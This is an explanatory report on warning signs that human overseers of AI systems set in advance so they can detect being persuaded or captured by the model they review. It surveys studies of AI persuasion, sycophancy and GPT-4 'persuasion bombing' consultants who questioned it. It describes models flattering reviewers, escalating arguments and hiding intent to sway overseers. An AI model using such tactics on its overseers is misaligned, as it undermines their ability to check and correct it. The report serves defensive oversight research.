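# Warning signs that human overseers of AI set in advance against being persuaded by it

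## What a tripwire against persuasion is

A tripwire against persuasion is a warning sign that a person overseeing an AI system chooses in advance, together with an action that must follow if the sign appears. It is meant to catch cases where the overseer comes to agree with the system for reasons they would earlier have rejected, and does not notice the change.

Suppose a company runs an AI model as an agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own. Most of the agent's steps need no permission, but it has to file a request for the few risky ones, such as writing to the live customer database or deleting old backups. Once a week a reviewer approves or refuses each request. She can question the model about a request, and it replies with reasons, often good ones. In January she refuses about half of the requests, and by June she refuses one in ten. The agent may now be asking for less,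 her early worries may have been unfounded, or five months of argument may have worn her down. Her own opinion about which of these happened is not much help, since her judgement is what is in doubt.

An *overseer* is anyone whose job is to judge or check an AI system: a reviewer, a red-teamer who probes a model for faults, or a monitor who watches its behaviour. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a seminar of computer scientists, lawyers, psychologists and others, treats human oversight as one safety layer within a larger system of risk management. On that account, good oversight also reduces "risks introduced by human intervention". An overseer whom the system has won over is one such risk. *Capture* means a lasting shift of an overseer's judgement towards what the system favours, produced by its influence and not by evidence the overseer would have accepted beforehand. A reviewer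 who waves one request through on a tired afternoon has not been captured, and neither has one who changes her mind for good because an engineer showed her that the database has hourly backups. Capture is a practical worry because AI models were more persuasive than practised human persuaders in the experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). MIT Sloan also quotes the researcher Steven Randazzo's warning that the human safety check is "prone to persuasion bombing", in which a model keeps arguing for its answer until the person gives in.

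A *precommitment* is a choice someone makes now to limit or direct their own later choices. The usual example is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before the ship came within earshot of the Sirens. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a framework for governing AI systems, uses the story to illustrate "precommitment against future capture". It supports the rule that people must be able to revise a system's constraints, but that nobody should honour a request for revision from someone whom the environment has predictably captured. Psychiatry's version of precommitment is the Ulysses contract. For the reviewer, precommitment means deciding in January that under certain conditions she will lose the power to approve requests alone, whatever she thinks of the idea in June. A *tripwire* supplies those conditions. It is a sign with a threshold that triggers a response, all specified in advance.

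### Persuasion and manipulation

A tripwire has to leave room for good arguments, because a reviewer who never changed her mind would be useless. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on a belief or action that a person could in theory resist, and divides it into two main forms. Rational persuasion offers "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence", which the listener can weigh. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. It is often hidden, bypassing reason altogether because the target is unaware of it, but it can also work against reason openly, as when a plea stirs pity in someone who can see what the plea is for.

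The model is using rational persuasion if it tells the reviewer that a database holds only test data, a claim she can check, but it is manipulating her if it praises her for being less rigid than the other reviewers.

Real conversations mix the two. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise while shaming the client's body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise reports that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The difficulty also affects measurement. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100 before they discussed it with a model. The researchers call their measure of the change afterwards "persuasive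 efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy, because either sort of cue may change a person's belief.

Honest reasons can also mislead. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine a sound argument that convinces someone to give a child a nutritious meal, when that person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one ingredient. The reviewer is in a similar position when the model gives her four true reasons to grant access and she does not know of a fifth fact that is a reason against it.

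A tripwire has to depend on whether a reviewer changed her verdict without learning anything checkable that would explain the change. A colleague could determine this from a log. It is a cruder question than whether the AI manipulated her, but nobody has an agreed test for manipulation.

### The five parts

A working tripwire has five parts. The *baseline* is a record of the overseer's verdict, confidence and usual behaviour, made before the overseer hears the system's case. The *sign* is something observable that tends to accompany capture, and the *threshold* is how much of it triggers a response. The *watcher* is the person or program that looks for the sign. The *response* is the action that follows, agreed in advance so that nobody has to argue for it at the time. The complete example below is for the reviewer, and its numbers are illustrative, not taken from a study.

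| Part | The reviewer's tripwire |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Before opening the model's case, the reviewer reads the bare request, logs "approve" or "refuse", and rates from 0 to 100 how confident she is that approval would be safe. She cannot edit the entry afterwards. |
| Sign | After an exchange with the model she turns a logged refusal into an approval, and the log contains no new fact that someone confirmed without relying on the model. |
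| Threshold | Three such reversals within any four weeks. |
| Watcher | A colleague who never talks to the model reads the log every Friday. |
| Response | On the next working day the colleague suspends her power to approve for two weeks and freezes the three approvals. A second reviewer, who has not seen the model's arguments, decides those requests afresh. She may object in writing, but an objection delays nothing. |

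Suppose the agent asks for write access to the live customer database. The reviewer logs a refusal and a confidence of 30 that access would be safe. The agent replies that its own copy of the data is a week old and that the task will fail without access. She approves and raises her confidence to 75, a belief shift of 45 points. This reversal counts as the first of three if she took the agent's word for it, but not if she called the database team and they confirmed that the copy is out of date.

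The rule makes mistakes in both directions. If a model points out a real flaw in her reasoning without adding a new fact, the colleague will still record a reversal. The rule will also miss a model that persuades her with true but one-sided facts. These errors are tolerable if the response is to have someone else take a fresh look, but not if it is to dismiss the model's argument.

The tripwire has a worse gap that appears over months. If the model's influence on the overseer lasts, it will also change her first verdicts, and she will log "approve" before reading the model's case. The tripwire will then never fire, because she has no refusal to reverse. She also needs a second tripwire that compares her first verdicts in June with those she gave in January.

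Some existing precautions have only one or two of the parts. The forum post *Take precautionary measures against superhuman AI persuasion* describes how the writer's grandparents publicly pledged not to buy a timeshare, then spent several hours alone with a salesman in return for a free holiday and fell for the scheme. One anecdote proves little, but it illustrates a precommitment with no third party watching. Letters to Strangers' *tips for navigating AI*, a guide for ordinary chatbot users, goes further. It lists questions to answer regularly, such as whether a chatbot has confirmed beliefs that other people doubted, and recommends going over the answers with a friend, so that catching a slow drift does not depend on the user alone. It sets no score at which action is required. That may suit people looking after their own habits, but it would leave a reviewer who can open a live database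 to an AI agent to decide what to do next when their own judgement is in question.

### Older uses of the word

In AI safety, a tripwire has usually meant a mechanism that monitors the AI. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists tripwires among the ways of limiting what a powerful AI can do. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, developers run tests that the system is unaware of and switch it off if it crosses a set limit. They might add a "honey pot", bait that draws a system with bad aims into an action that reveals them. *Tripwire*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki for researchers, uses the term in the same way, for a mechanism that detects signs that a system is misaligned (pursuing something other than what its makers intended) and shuts it down automatically.

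Policy writers use "tripwire" to mean a level of capability. Karnofsky's paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), builds on "if-then commitments", under which a company must have protective measures Y in place if a model has capability X, and must delay development or deployment if necessary. One of the paper's six candidate tripwires concerns persuasion. A model would cross it by making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective, which could be measured in votes changed per dollar. A company could learn from such a result that its reviewers face a strong persuader, but not whether any particular reviewer's views have changed.

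The tripwires in this report are used to monitor the human reviewer. They are harder to keep reliable than tests of an AI, which developers can conceal from it, because the reviewer helped to write her own tripwire and knows what triggers it. Once the AI has persuaded her, she could avoid triggering it by recording a doubtful claim as a confirmed fact, quite possibly in good faith.

One of Karnofsky's criticisms still applies to tripwires against persuasion. He found that company frameworks described their thresholds in terms such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which leave much room for interpretation once a model performs well enough for the wording to matter. He recommends describing each tripwire precisely enough to guide the design of a test. A reviewer whose tripwire is "if I become noticeably more lenient" has made the same mistake. A tripwire of three unexplained reversals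 in four weeks would leave her less room for interpretation.

### The state of the direct evidence

Forum posts from 2025 proposed that AI companies limit how long staff talk to newly trained models, have staff work in pairs, and re-screen staff regularly. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published trial measuring whether tripwires work when overseers of AI set them for themselves.

The nearest thing is an experiment in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), which divided 150 American adults from the general public into five groups of thirty. Each participant used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to manipulate participants at ten fixed points by flattering them, favouring a brand, claiming human memories, slipping in topics nobody had asked for, or encouraging harmful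 choices. At one point it promoted a hotel that was rated lower and priced higher than the alternative. The researchers counted how often participants went along with the manipulation.

| What participants received | Steered choices they followed | Compared with no help (corrected p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | |
| Definitions of the five tactics beforehand | 60.0% | not significant (0.073) |
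| The definitions, plus drafting an example | 59.3% | not significant (0.073) |
| A live warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | significant (0.004) |
| A live warning they had to answer in writing | 63.0% | not significant (0.147) |

The two groups that studied the tactics beforehand are most like an overseer who has warning signs in mind before a conversation starts. They followed the chatbot about 12 percentage points less often than people without help, but with thirty people per group, the trial was too small to tell whether studying the tactics helped. The difference between these groups and the people who got live warnings was not significant, so the trial also does not show that live warnings work better than advance study.

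The flagging results are more discouraging. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, yet 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones, and the typical participant flagged none even in the groups that had just read the definitions. Some may have noticed the manipulation and not bothered to flag it. Still, the result counts against relying on an overseer alone to notice when her own tripwire has been triggered.

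The experiment differs from the reviewer's case in several ways. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose the signs without input from the participants. The signs were in the chatbot's messages, not in the participants' own behaviour. No threshold required anyone to act. The sessions lasted 30 to 40 minutes, which is too short to reveal a lasting shift in judgement.

In a larger study, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested something simpler, a short warning that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The 3,208 American participants rated their views on a political topic, talked with a model instructed to shift them, and rated their views again. Some read the warning first. It cut the change in attitudes by about half (48%, 95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), or roughly two points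 on a 100-point scale when Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points. Telling people which way the model would argue had no detectable further effect.

Forewarning therefore has some effect, even when it is brief and general. But these participants did not choose warning signs or commit to anything in advance. The study also leaves open whether they resisted weak arguments in particular or arguments in general, and Orchinik and Rand call for work on making people more discerning, not just more sceptical. A reviewer who discounts everything the model tells her will turn down sound requests along with dangerous ones.

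No trial has tested a complete tripwire, so the evidence has to come from studies of its separate parts and from fields such as psychiatry and auditing, where people have had to guard against failures of judgement for much longer.

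## How reviewers are persuaded and why they seldom notice

A reviewer needs to set warning signs in advance only if a model can shift her judgement and she is unlikely to notice. Experiments support both points, although few involved people whose job was to check an AI.

### How strong the pressure is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, compares how well AI models and several kinds of human persuader change people's views. Each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of participants who had only chatted with a model about a neutral topic. They told the persuading models to rely on information,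 and gave most of the human persuaders time to prepare and a chance to win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
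| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues and researched them for about eight hours | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models moved people by about 13 points. The gap between the models and the coached debaters is slightly larger than that figure implies, because the researchers compared the debaters with the models in the debaters' own round. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a model raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser.

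The models' advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 almost at once. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted how far people moved better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. A reviewer who receives six paragraphs in support of an access request has a similar problem, because she may have time to check only three of the claims and the others may still sway her.

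When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, so one conversation will rarely be enough to cause capture. But the reviewer talks to the same model every week, and the experiments did not test the effect of forty conversations on one subject. Persuasion was also probably easier in the experiments than it would be in her situation, because the participants had no duty to refuse bad proposals and the models were instructed to persuade, which a company's agent normally would not be.

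A model can also sway people without arguing. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in 32.7% of trials when the AI disagreed with them, and in 0.3% when it agreed. Some deference was reasonable, because the researchers had described the AI as trained for the task. The reviewer has a similar reason to defer to a model that knows the company's software better than she does.

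### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

The closest evidence on people in a checking role comes from a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees, which Walsh describes for MIT Sloan in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The consultants used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers, among them Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo and Hila Lifshitz, logged all 4,339 prompts. In many exchanges a consultant asked the model to clarify or justify its advice, and the researchers classified the rhetoric in its replies.

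The replies escalated in three stages. At first GPT-4 defended its recommendation with more statistics and analysis. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* reports that this included large volumes the consultants had not requested. If a consultant pressed further, GPT-4 apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept its conclusion. If the questioning continued, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. It might tell a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" and write about what "we" had found.

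This is a problem for overseers, because they ordinarily check an answer by asking questions. When the reviewer asks why the agent needs write access, she gets a longer argument for it, and each further doubt she raises gives her more of that argument to read. Walsh passes on the advice to check facts outside the chat, which at least breaks this loop.

The study measured the model's behaviour much better than its effect on people. Walsh does not report how many consultants gave in, or what each of them thought before hearing the model's case. Lifshitz's conclusion that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised" therefore goes well beyond the published numbers. Stephen Downes, a blogger, objects that the model was an old one and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If it had none, GPT-4 was perhaps only defending a reasonable recommendation, as a consultant might.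 The size of the study is also slightly unclear, because Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants, possibly the larger group from which the 72 came.

Giving way to a model can also be the right decision. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that when a question had a right answer, talking to a model made people's answers more accurate on average, even though the model measurably flattered them. It also made them more confident. A reviewer's confidence may therefore rise after good advice, so a rise alone does not show that something has gone wrong.

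### Whether people notice a change in their own views

Asking people whether they have changed their minds is an unreliable way to find out, because they tend to remember their earlier views as closer to their current ones than they were.

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, studied this using American students' belief in the claim that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. At the start of a semester, students rated the claim from 1 (complete disbelief) to 9 (complete belief). Seven to eleven weeks later, 128 students who had given ratings of 1 to 3 or 7 to 9 took part in the first of two experiments. Each read an article of about 1,900 words that used the research to argue for or against their own view. They were told that the article would present only one side. They then rated the claim again and tried to recall their first rating.

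Wolfe and Williams thus had numbers for each student's original belief, current belief and memory of the original. The students' memories leaned towards their current beliefs, whereas a student who was aware of having changed would have remembered a number close to the original. Those who had read the opposing article changed their beliefs more, which statistically explained why they recalled their original beliefs less accurately. The bias did not depend on how well the students had understood the article.

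The same thing could happen to the reviewer. Suppose she was 30% confident in January that a certain kind of access was safe, and is 75% confident by June. If she remembers the January figure as 60%, she will conclude that she has become a little more relaxed, when she has reversed her position. Checking a written record would correct her mistake, but sincerely trying to remember might not.

Psychologists had found this pattern in attitudes long before. Wolfe and Williams trace it to work by Bem and McConnell in 1970, and describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman. High-school students first gave their views on bussing pupils between districts to racially integrate schools. They then discussed the question in small groups where everyone shared their view except one member, who was secretly working with the researchers and argued strongly for the opposite side. The students moved towards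 that person's position. When they later recalled their original views, their recollections were closer to their new views than to the ones they had first reported.

The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people recall an old attitude by starting from their present one and asking themselves whether they are likely to have changed. If they assume their opinions on such matters are stable, they reconstruct a past opinion that matches the current one. On this account, a reviewer who is proud of her consistency may find it harder to notice that her opinion has drifted.

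These results carry over only partly to reviewers of AI. Wolfe and Williams chose spanking as their topic partly because most students had no children and probably held their views loosely. A reviewer who has refused the same kind of request for months may remember her reasons better. Misremembering an old view weeks later also differs from failing to notice an influence as it happens. Other researchers have studied the latter with AI.

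### Whether people notice the influence itself

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments in which 2,582 participants wrote short essays on questions such as standardised testing or the death penalty. As they wrote, some received AI suggestions for continuing their sentences that the researchers had biased towards one side. A person who typed "In my view" might see a suggested ending that called the death penalty unconstitutional, and could accept it by pressing one key.

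People who wrote with a biased AI autocomplete tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. It was larger than the shift among people who read the same arguments as a list. In the second experiment, the researchers had recorded everyone's opinion weeks earlier, and they found that people with the tool had moved from their starting points while the control group had not. Yet about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced" (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*), and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

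An overseer may use this kind of tool too. If the reviewer lets a model draft her weekly summary of the requests, the draft can influence her without any argument for her to remember. She can reject every sentence it offers and still adopt its view of what the summary should cover.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied commercial influence by asking 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. They could keep the book or exchange it for a dollar. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so a person choosing blindly would pick one 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, or zero if the participant noticed no steering.

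| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

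Only 22.3% of participants who used the openly persuading chatbot reported any steering, but those who did judged the books with 80.1% accuracy. Hiding the chatbot's intent made the steering harder to detect but less effective. A model that hid its intent from an overseer might lose effectiveness in a similar way, but in this experiment the hidden version still drew far more people to sponsored books than the search engine did.

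Flattery is hard to notice because people who are told they are right have little reason to suspect a fault. Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them *sycophancy*. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that model more than a less agreeable one and rated its responses as better. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, adds that participants often described such models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

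Nearly all these participants were members of the public, but Requarth, who writes about scientists' use of AI, collects evidence that trained overseers might do no better. In one experiment, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price influenced their valuations as strongly as it did the students'. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and credited the features of the house and their professional judgement. A distinction Requarth draws may explain the result. Experts are good at seeing that a particular suggestion is wrong, but noticing that their whole sense of a problem has shifted is a different skill.

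He also points out that nobody has followed scientists who use AI in their own field to look for such shifts over time. Overseers could be more resistant than estate agents, but for now their saying so is poor evidence, because the agents said the same about themselves.

### Whether general warnings help

If people miss the influence, the easiest remedy is to tell them about it beforehand. As the previous section described, Orchinik and Rand found that a short warning roughly halved the effect of a model that argued about politics, which moved unwarned participants by about 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. The warning did not detectably lower participants' trust in AI in general, which suggests that it did more than make them dislike the technology. Orchinik and Rand drew on older research into forewarning, including experiments by Petty and Cacioppo in 1977 and two meta-analyses by Wood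 and Quinn in 2003. The idea is that people resist more once they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them.

Warnings did much worse in three other experiments. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 participants discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as justified. Some saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. One version said only that the chatbot was an AI, and had no detectable effect. A second warned that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a third added that this harms relationships and well-being.

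The two stronger labels made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as slightly less objective, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the participants' answers vary). But people who had seen the labels were about as sure as everyone else that they had been in the right, and no more willing to make amends. They also felt just as understood and cared for by the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through those feelings, which a factual label does not change.

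The experiment rules out a large benefit from the stronger labels more firmly than a small one. Those labels may have lowered people's belief that they were right by up to 0.2 standard deviations. Because no group used a neutral chatbot, it is unclear how much of the flattery's effect a drop of that size would have removed.

In the second experiment of Williams-Ceci and colleagues, some participants learned before writing that the suggestions were biased, and others learned right after. Neither group's views shifted less than those of people who had no warning. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the warning to work because similar measures had helped against misinformation.

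In the third case, the labelled chatbot of Salvi and colleagues, users knew that it would promote certain books and could see which ones, but 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the labels. That difference was not statistically significant. Judging by the published standard errors, the true effect lies between a fall of about 12 percentage points and a rise of one. The labels would have had to cause a fall of about 19 points to halve the chatbot's lead over the search engine, so a benefit as large as the one Orchinik and Rand found is very unlikely here. However, some shoppers may have noticed the label and not cared, since a sponsored book can still be a good one.

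The conflict may arise because a warning helps people resist an argument when they can see that it is one. Orchinik and Rand's models usually argued against what the participant already believed, so a warned participant knew what to resist. In the other three experiments, the AI took the participant's side, finished their sentences or helped them shop. None of these studies tested the same warning in both kinds of setting, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, a warning would help the reviewer when the agent argues openly against her refusal, but less when it praises her thoroughness or drafts her notes.

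Theoretical work also suggests that knowing about the danger may not be enough. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. According to PPC Land, an agreeable chatbot could lead even these users to confident false beliefs, and warning them reduced the problem but did not remove it. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, and real people may be more or less stubborn than ideal reasoners, but it does show that people can be misled without being careless.

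### Whether training does better

Training takes more effort than a warning but might have a deeper effect. Some existing training works like a vaccine, using a game to expose people to manipulative techniques so that they recognise them later. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) instead taught people about the source of the persuasion. In their tutorial, participants play a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers and choose the response that a reward system prefers. Along the way, they see how a model comes to use emotional appeals and personalisation.

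Fan and colleagues gave the tutorial to 141 people and showed another 133 a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that sought a donation to charity, tried to get money out of them without giving a reason, or recommended a hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial, so if half the untrained people gave in, about 37% of the trained people would. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4% to a 65% reduction. The chatbots also made their attempts shortly after the tutorial, so nobody knows whether the benefit would last through a year of reviewing.

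The training may also have improved people's discernment, which an employer of overseers should want. Among those who paid anything, trained participants gave more to the charity than untrained ones (about $72 against $62) and less to the chatbot that had no good reason to ask ($43 against $61). These averages leave out everyone who paid nothing, and Fan and colleagues report no test of whether the differences could be due to chance.

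Resisting persuasion and knowing when it has succeeded are different abilities, and training may improve only the first. Requarth describes an experiment in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from an American law-school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately. This correlation does not show that lessons about AI cause overconfidence, but it is a reason to test trained reviewers on actual cases rather than ask them how alert they feel.

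### What an overseer's own sense of being persuaded is worth

If the reviewer chose "I feel that the model is steering me" as one of her signs, its usefulness would depend on its *sensitivity* (the share of real cases in which it appears) and its *false-alarm rate* (how often it appears when nothing is wrong). The book experiment allows a rough estimate of both. Among people whose chatbot was trying to persuade them, 22.3% reported feeling steered. Salvi and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that about 10% did among people whose chatbot only listed sponsored books first. The feeling was therefore about twice as common under active persuasion, but it was missing in more than three-quarters of those cases. When the chatbot concealed its intent, 14.6% felt steered, not far above the roughly 10% who did without active persuasion.

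These numbers measure capture only indirectly. Not everyone who used the persuading chatbot gave in to it, and listing sponsored books first is itself a mild form of steering. The numbers may also overstate how well the warning sign works, because a survey asked the shoppers directly whether they had noticed anything. A reviewer would have to raise the matter unprompted, which most participants in the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues failed to do.

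A sign such as "I have become more lenient" also requires the reviewer to compare herself with how she used to be, which she may misremember. Feeling wary doesn't protect her either. The participants who saw Ibrahim and colleagues' stronger labels trusted the chatbot less, but it influenced them about as much as before. If the reviewer takes her distrust of the model as proof that she is still independent, she may check less carefully than someone who never thought about her independence.

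The reviewer's sense that the model is pushing her is still worth following up, because the shoppers who noticed steering could usually name the right books. She could agree to call her colleague whenever she feels pushed, as long as neither of them treats a month without a call as a sign that her judgement is sound.

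## Recording a starting verdict and what would justify changing it

If the reviewer writes down her verdict on a request before the model argues for it, nobody has to rely on her memory to know how much her view changed. The record is more useful if she also writes down what would justify changing her verdict.

### The procedure

As in the tripwire described earlier, the reviewer logs a verdict and her confidence that approval would be safe before she reads the model's case. Here she also lists the evidence that would change her mind in either direction, and this list locks with the rest of the entry. She then reads the case, questions the model if she likes, and checks whatever she wants. Finally, she enters a new verdict and confidence, and notes each fact that changed her view and who confirmed it. Her colleague subtracts the first confidence from the second to get the belief shift, and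 compares it with the shift her list allowed.

Suppose the agent asks to delete all backups older than 90 days. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Step | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| First verdict | Refuse, confidence 25 |
| Would raise confidence to 50 | A storage engineer restores a recent backup without errors |
| Would raise it to 85, enough to approve | The same test succeeds, and the legal team confirms that no contract requires the old copies |
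| Would lower it to 5 | Some system has its only copy among the old backups |
| The model's case | Recent backups restore cleanly, no contract requires the old copies, storage is nearly full, and other companies delete after 60 days |
| What she checked | The engineer ran the test and it succeeded. She did not ask the legal team. |
| Final verdict | Approve, confidence 70 |

Her belief shifted by 45 points. Her list allowed 25 points for the successful test, so 20 are unexplained, and she approved without meeting her own condition for approval. A cruder rule, requiring only that someone confirm a new fact, would allow this reversal. Her list flags it because she had decided beforehand that the test alone was not enough. If she now calls the legal team and they agree with the model, the whole shift is explained and the approval can stand.

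Odds show how much evidence a shift requires. A confidence of 25 that deletion is safe means odds of 1 to 3, and a confidence of 70 means odds of 7 to 3, which is seven times higher. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, that increase is justified only if what she learned is seven times as likely if deletion is safe as if it is unsafe. The engineer's test accounts for a factor of three. The rest of the increase came from statements she did not check. If the model would have made those statements whether or not deletion was safe, they should not have changed her confidence.

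People normally move a long way towards advice, so a large shift is not suspicious in itself. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "weight of advice" as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the advice they receive. It is usually calculated by dividing the distance a person moved by the distance between their first answer and the advice. In a meta-analysis of 129 datasets, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) found that people moved 32% of the way towards an adviser who seemed poor and 48% towards one who seemed good. Experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, whether or not this improved their own. If the model's advice counts as a confidence of 100, the reviewer moved 45 of a possible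 75 points, or 60%. That is on the high side, but the comparison is rough because most of those studies concerned numerical estimates, not permissions. A tripwire set for any large shift would go off constantly, so the unexplained part of the shift is a better warning sign than its size.

The entries also help detect slow drift, when the model's influence has begun to affect even her first verdicts. In June, her colleague can slip a few of January's requests back into her queue with the names and dates changed. If she approves one she refused in January, the colleague can check her old list of what would justify approval and find out whether any of it has happened.

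### What deciding first achieves

Several experiments have tested the first step, deciding before seeing the AI's answer. None of them asked people to list what would change their minds.

In an early study, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong about a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the advice at once. Others decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to ask for it. These three designs were meant to make people think. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the other designs.

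That is only a partial improvement. On the same questions, people chose the right ingredient 8% of the time when the advice came at once, 27% under the three designs, and 49% with no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment shows little about deciding first in particular. Participants also rated the most protective designs worst, which suggests that busy reviewers will be tempted to skip the step.

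Professionals behaved similarly in a study by Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), *Who Goes First?* Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's opinion from the start, and eight saw it only after entering a provisional diagnosis. The AI put a red triangle beside a finding once its confidence reached 60%. Reaching that threshold raised the chance that a radiologist would report the finding by 24 percentage points in the first group and by 11 points in the second. The radiologists who decided first took no longer than the others.

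The radiologists who decided first then changed only 70 of 10,560 judgements, and kept their own answer in about 95% of the cases where the AI disagreed. The AI was more accurate than they were (94% against 90%), so they probably passed up useful corrections. They were also less inclined to ask for a colleague's opinion when the AI disagreed with them.

Deciding first does not always stop people from taking advice. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two puzzles that usually provoke a confident wrong answer. People without AI scored 33%, those who could consult ChatGPT from the start scored 49%, and those who could try the puzzle alone before consulting it scored 67%. The last group also asked ChatGPT about twice as many questions, perhaps because a failed attempt had shown them that they needed help. But ChatGPT's answers were always right, so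 the experiment did not test whether deciding first helps people resist a model that is wrong.

### The cost of a wrong first answer

A reviewer who commits to a mistaken refusal may defend it against good evidence. People tend to give their own first estimate too much weight. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants gave even the most accurate advisers less than half the weight, which was below the optimal level under a Bayesian model. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* mentions two possible causes. People may stay anchored to their starting number, or they may discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. The second cause should matter less with a language model, which supplies reasons at length.

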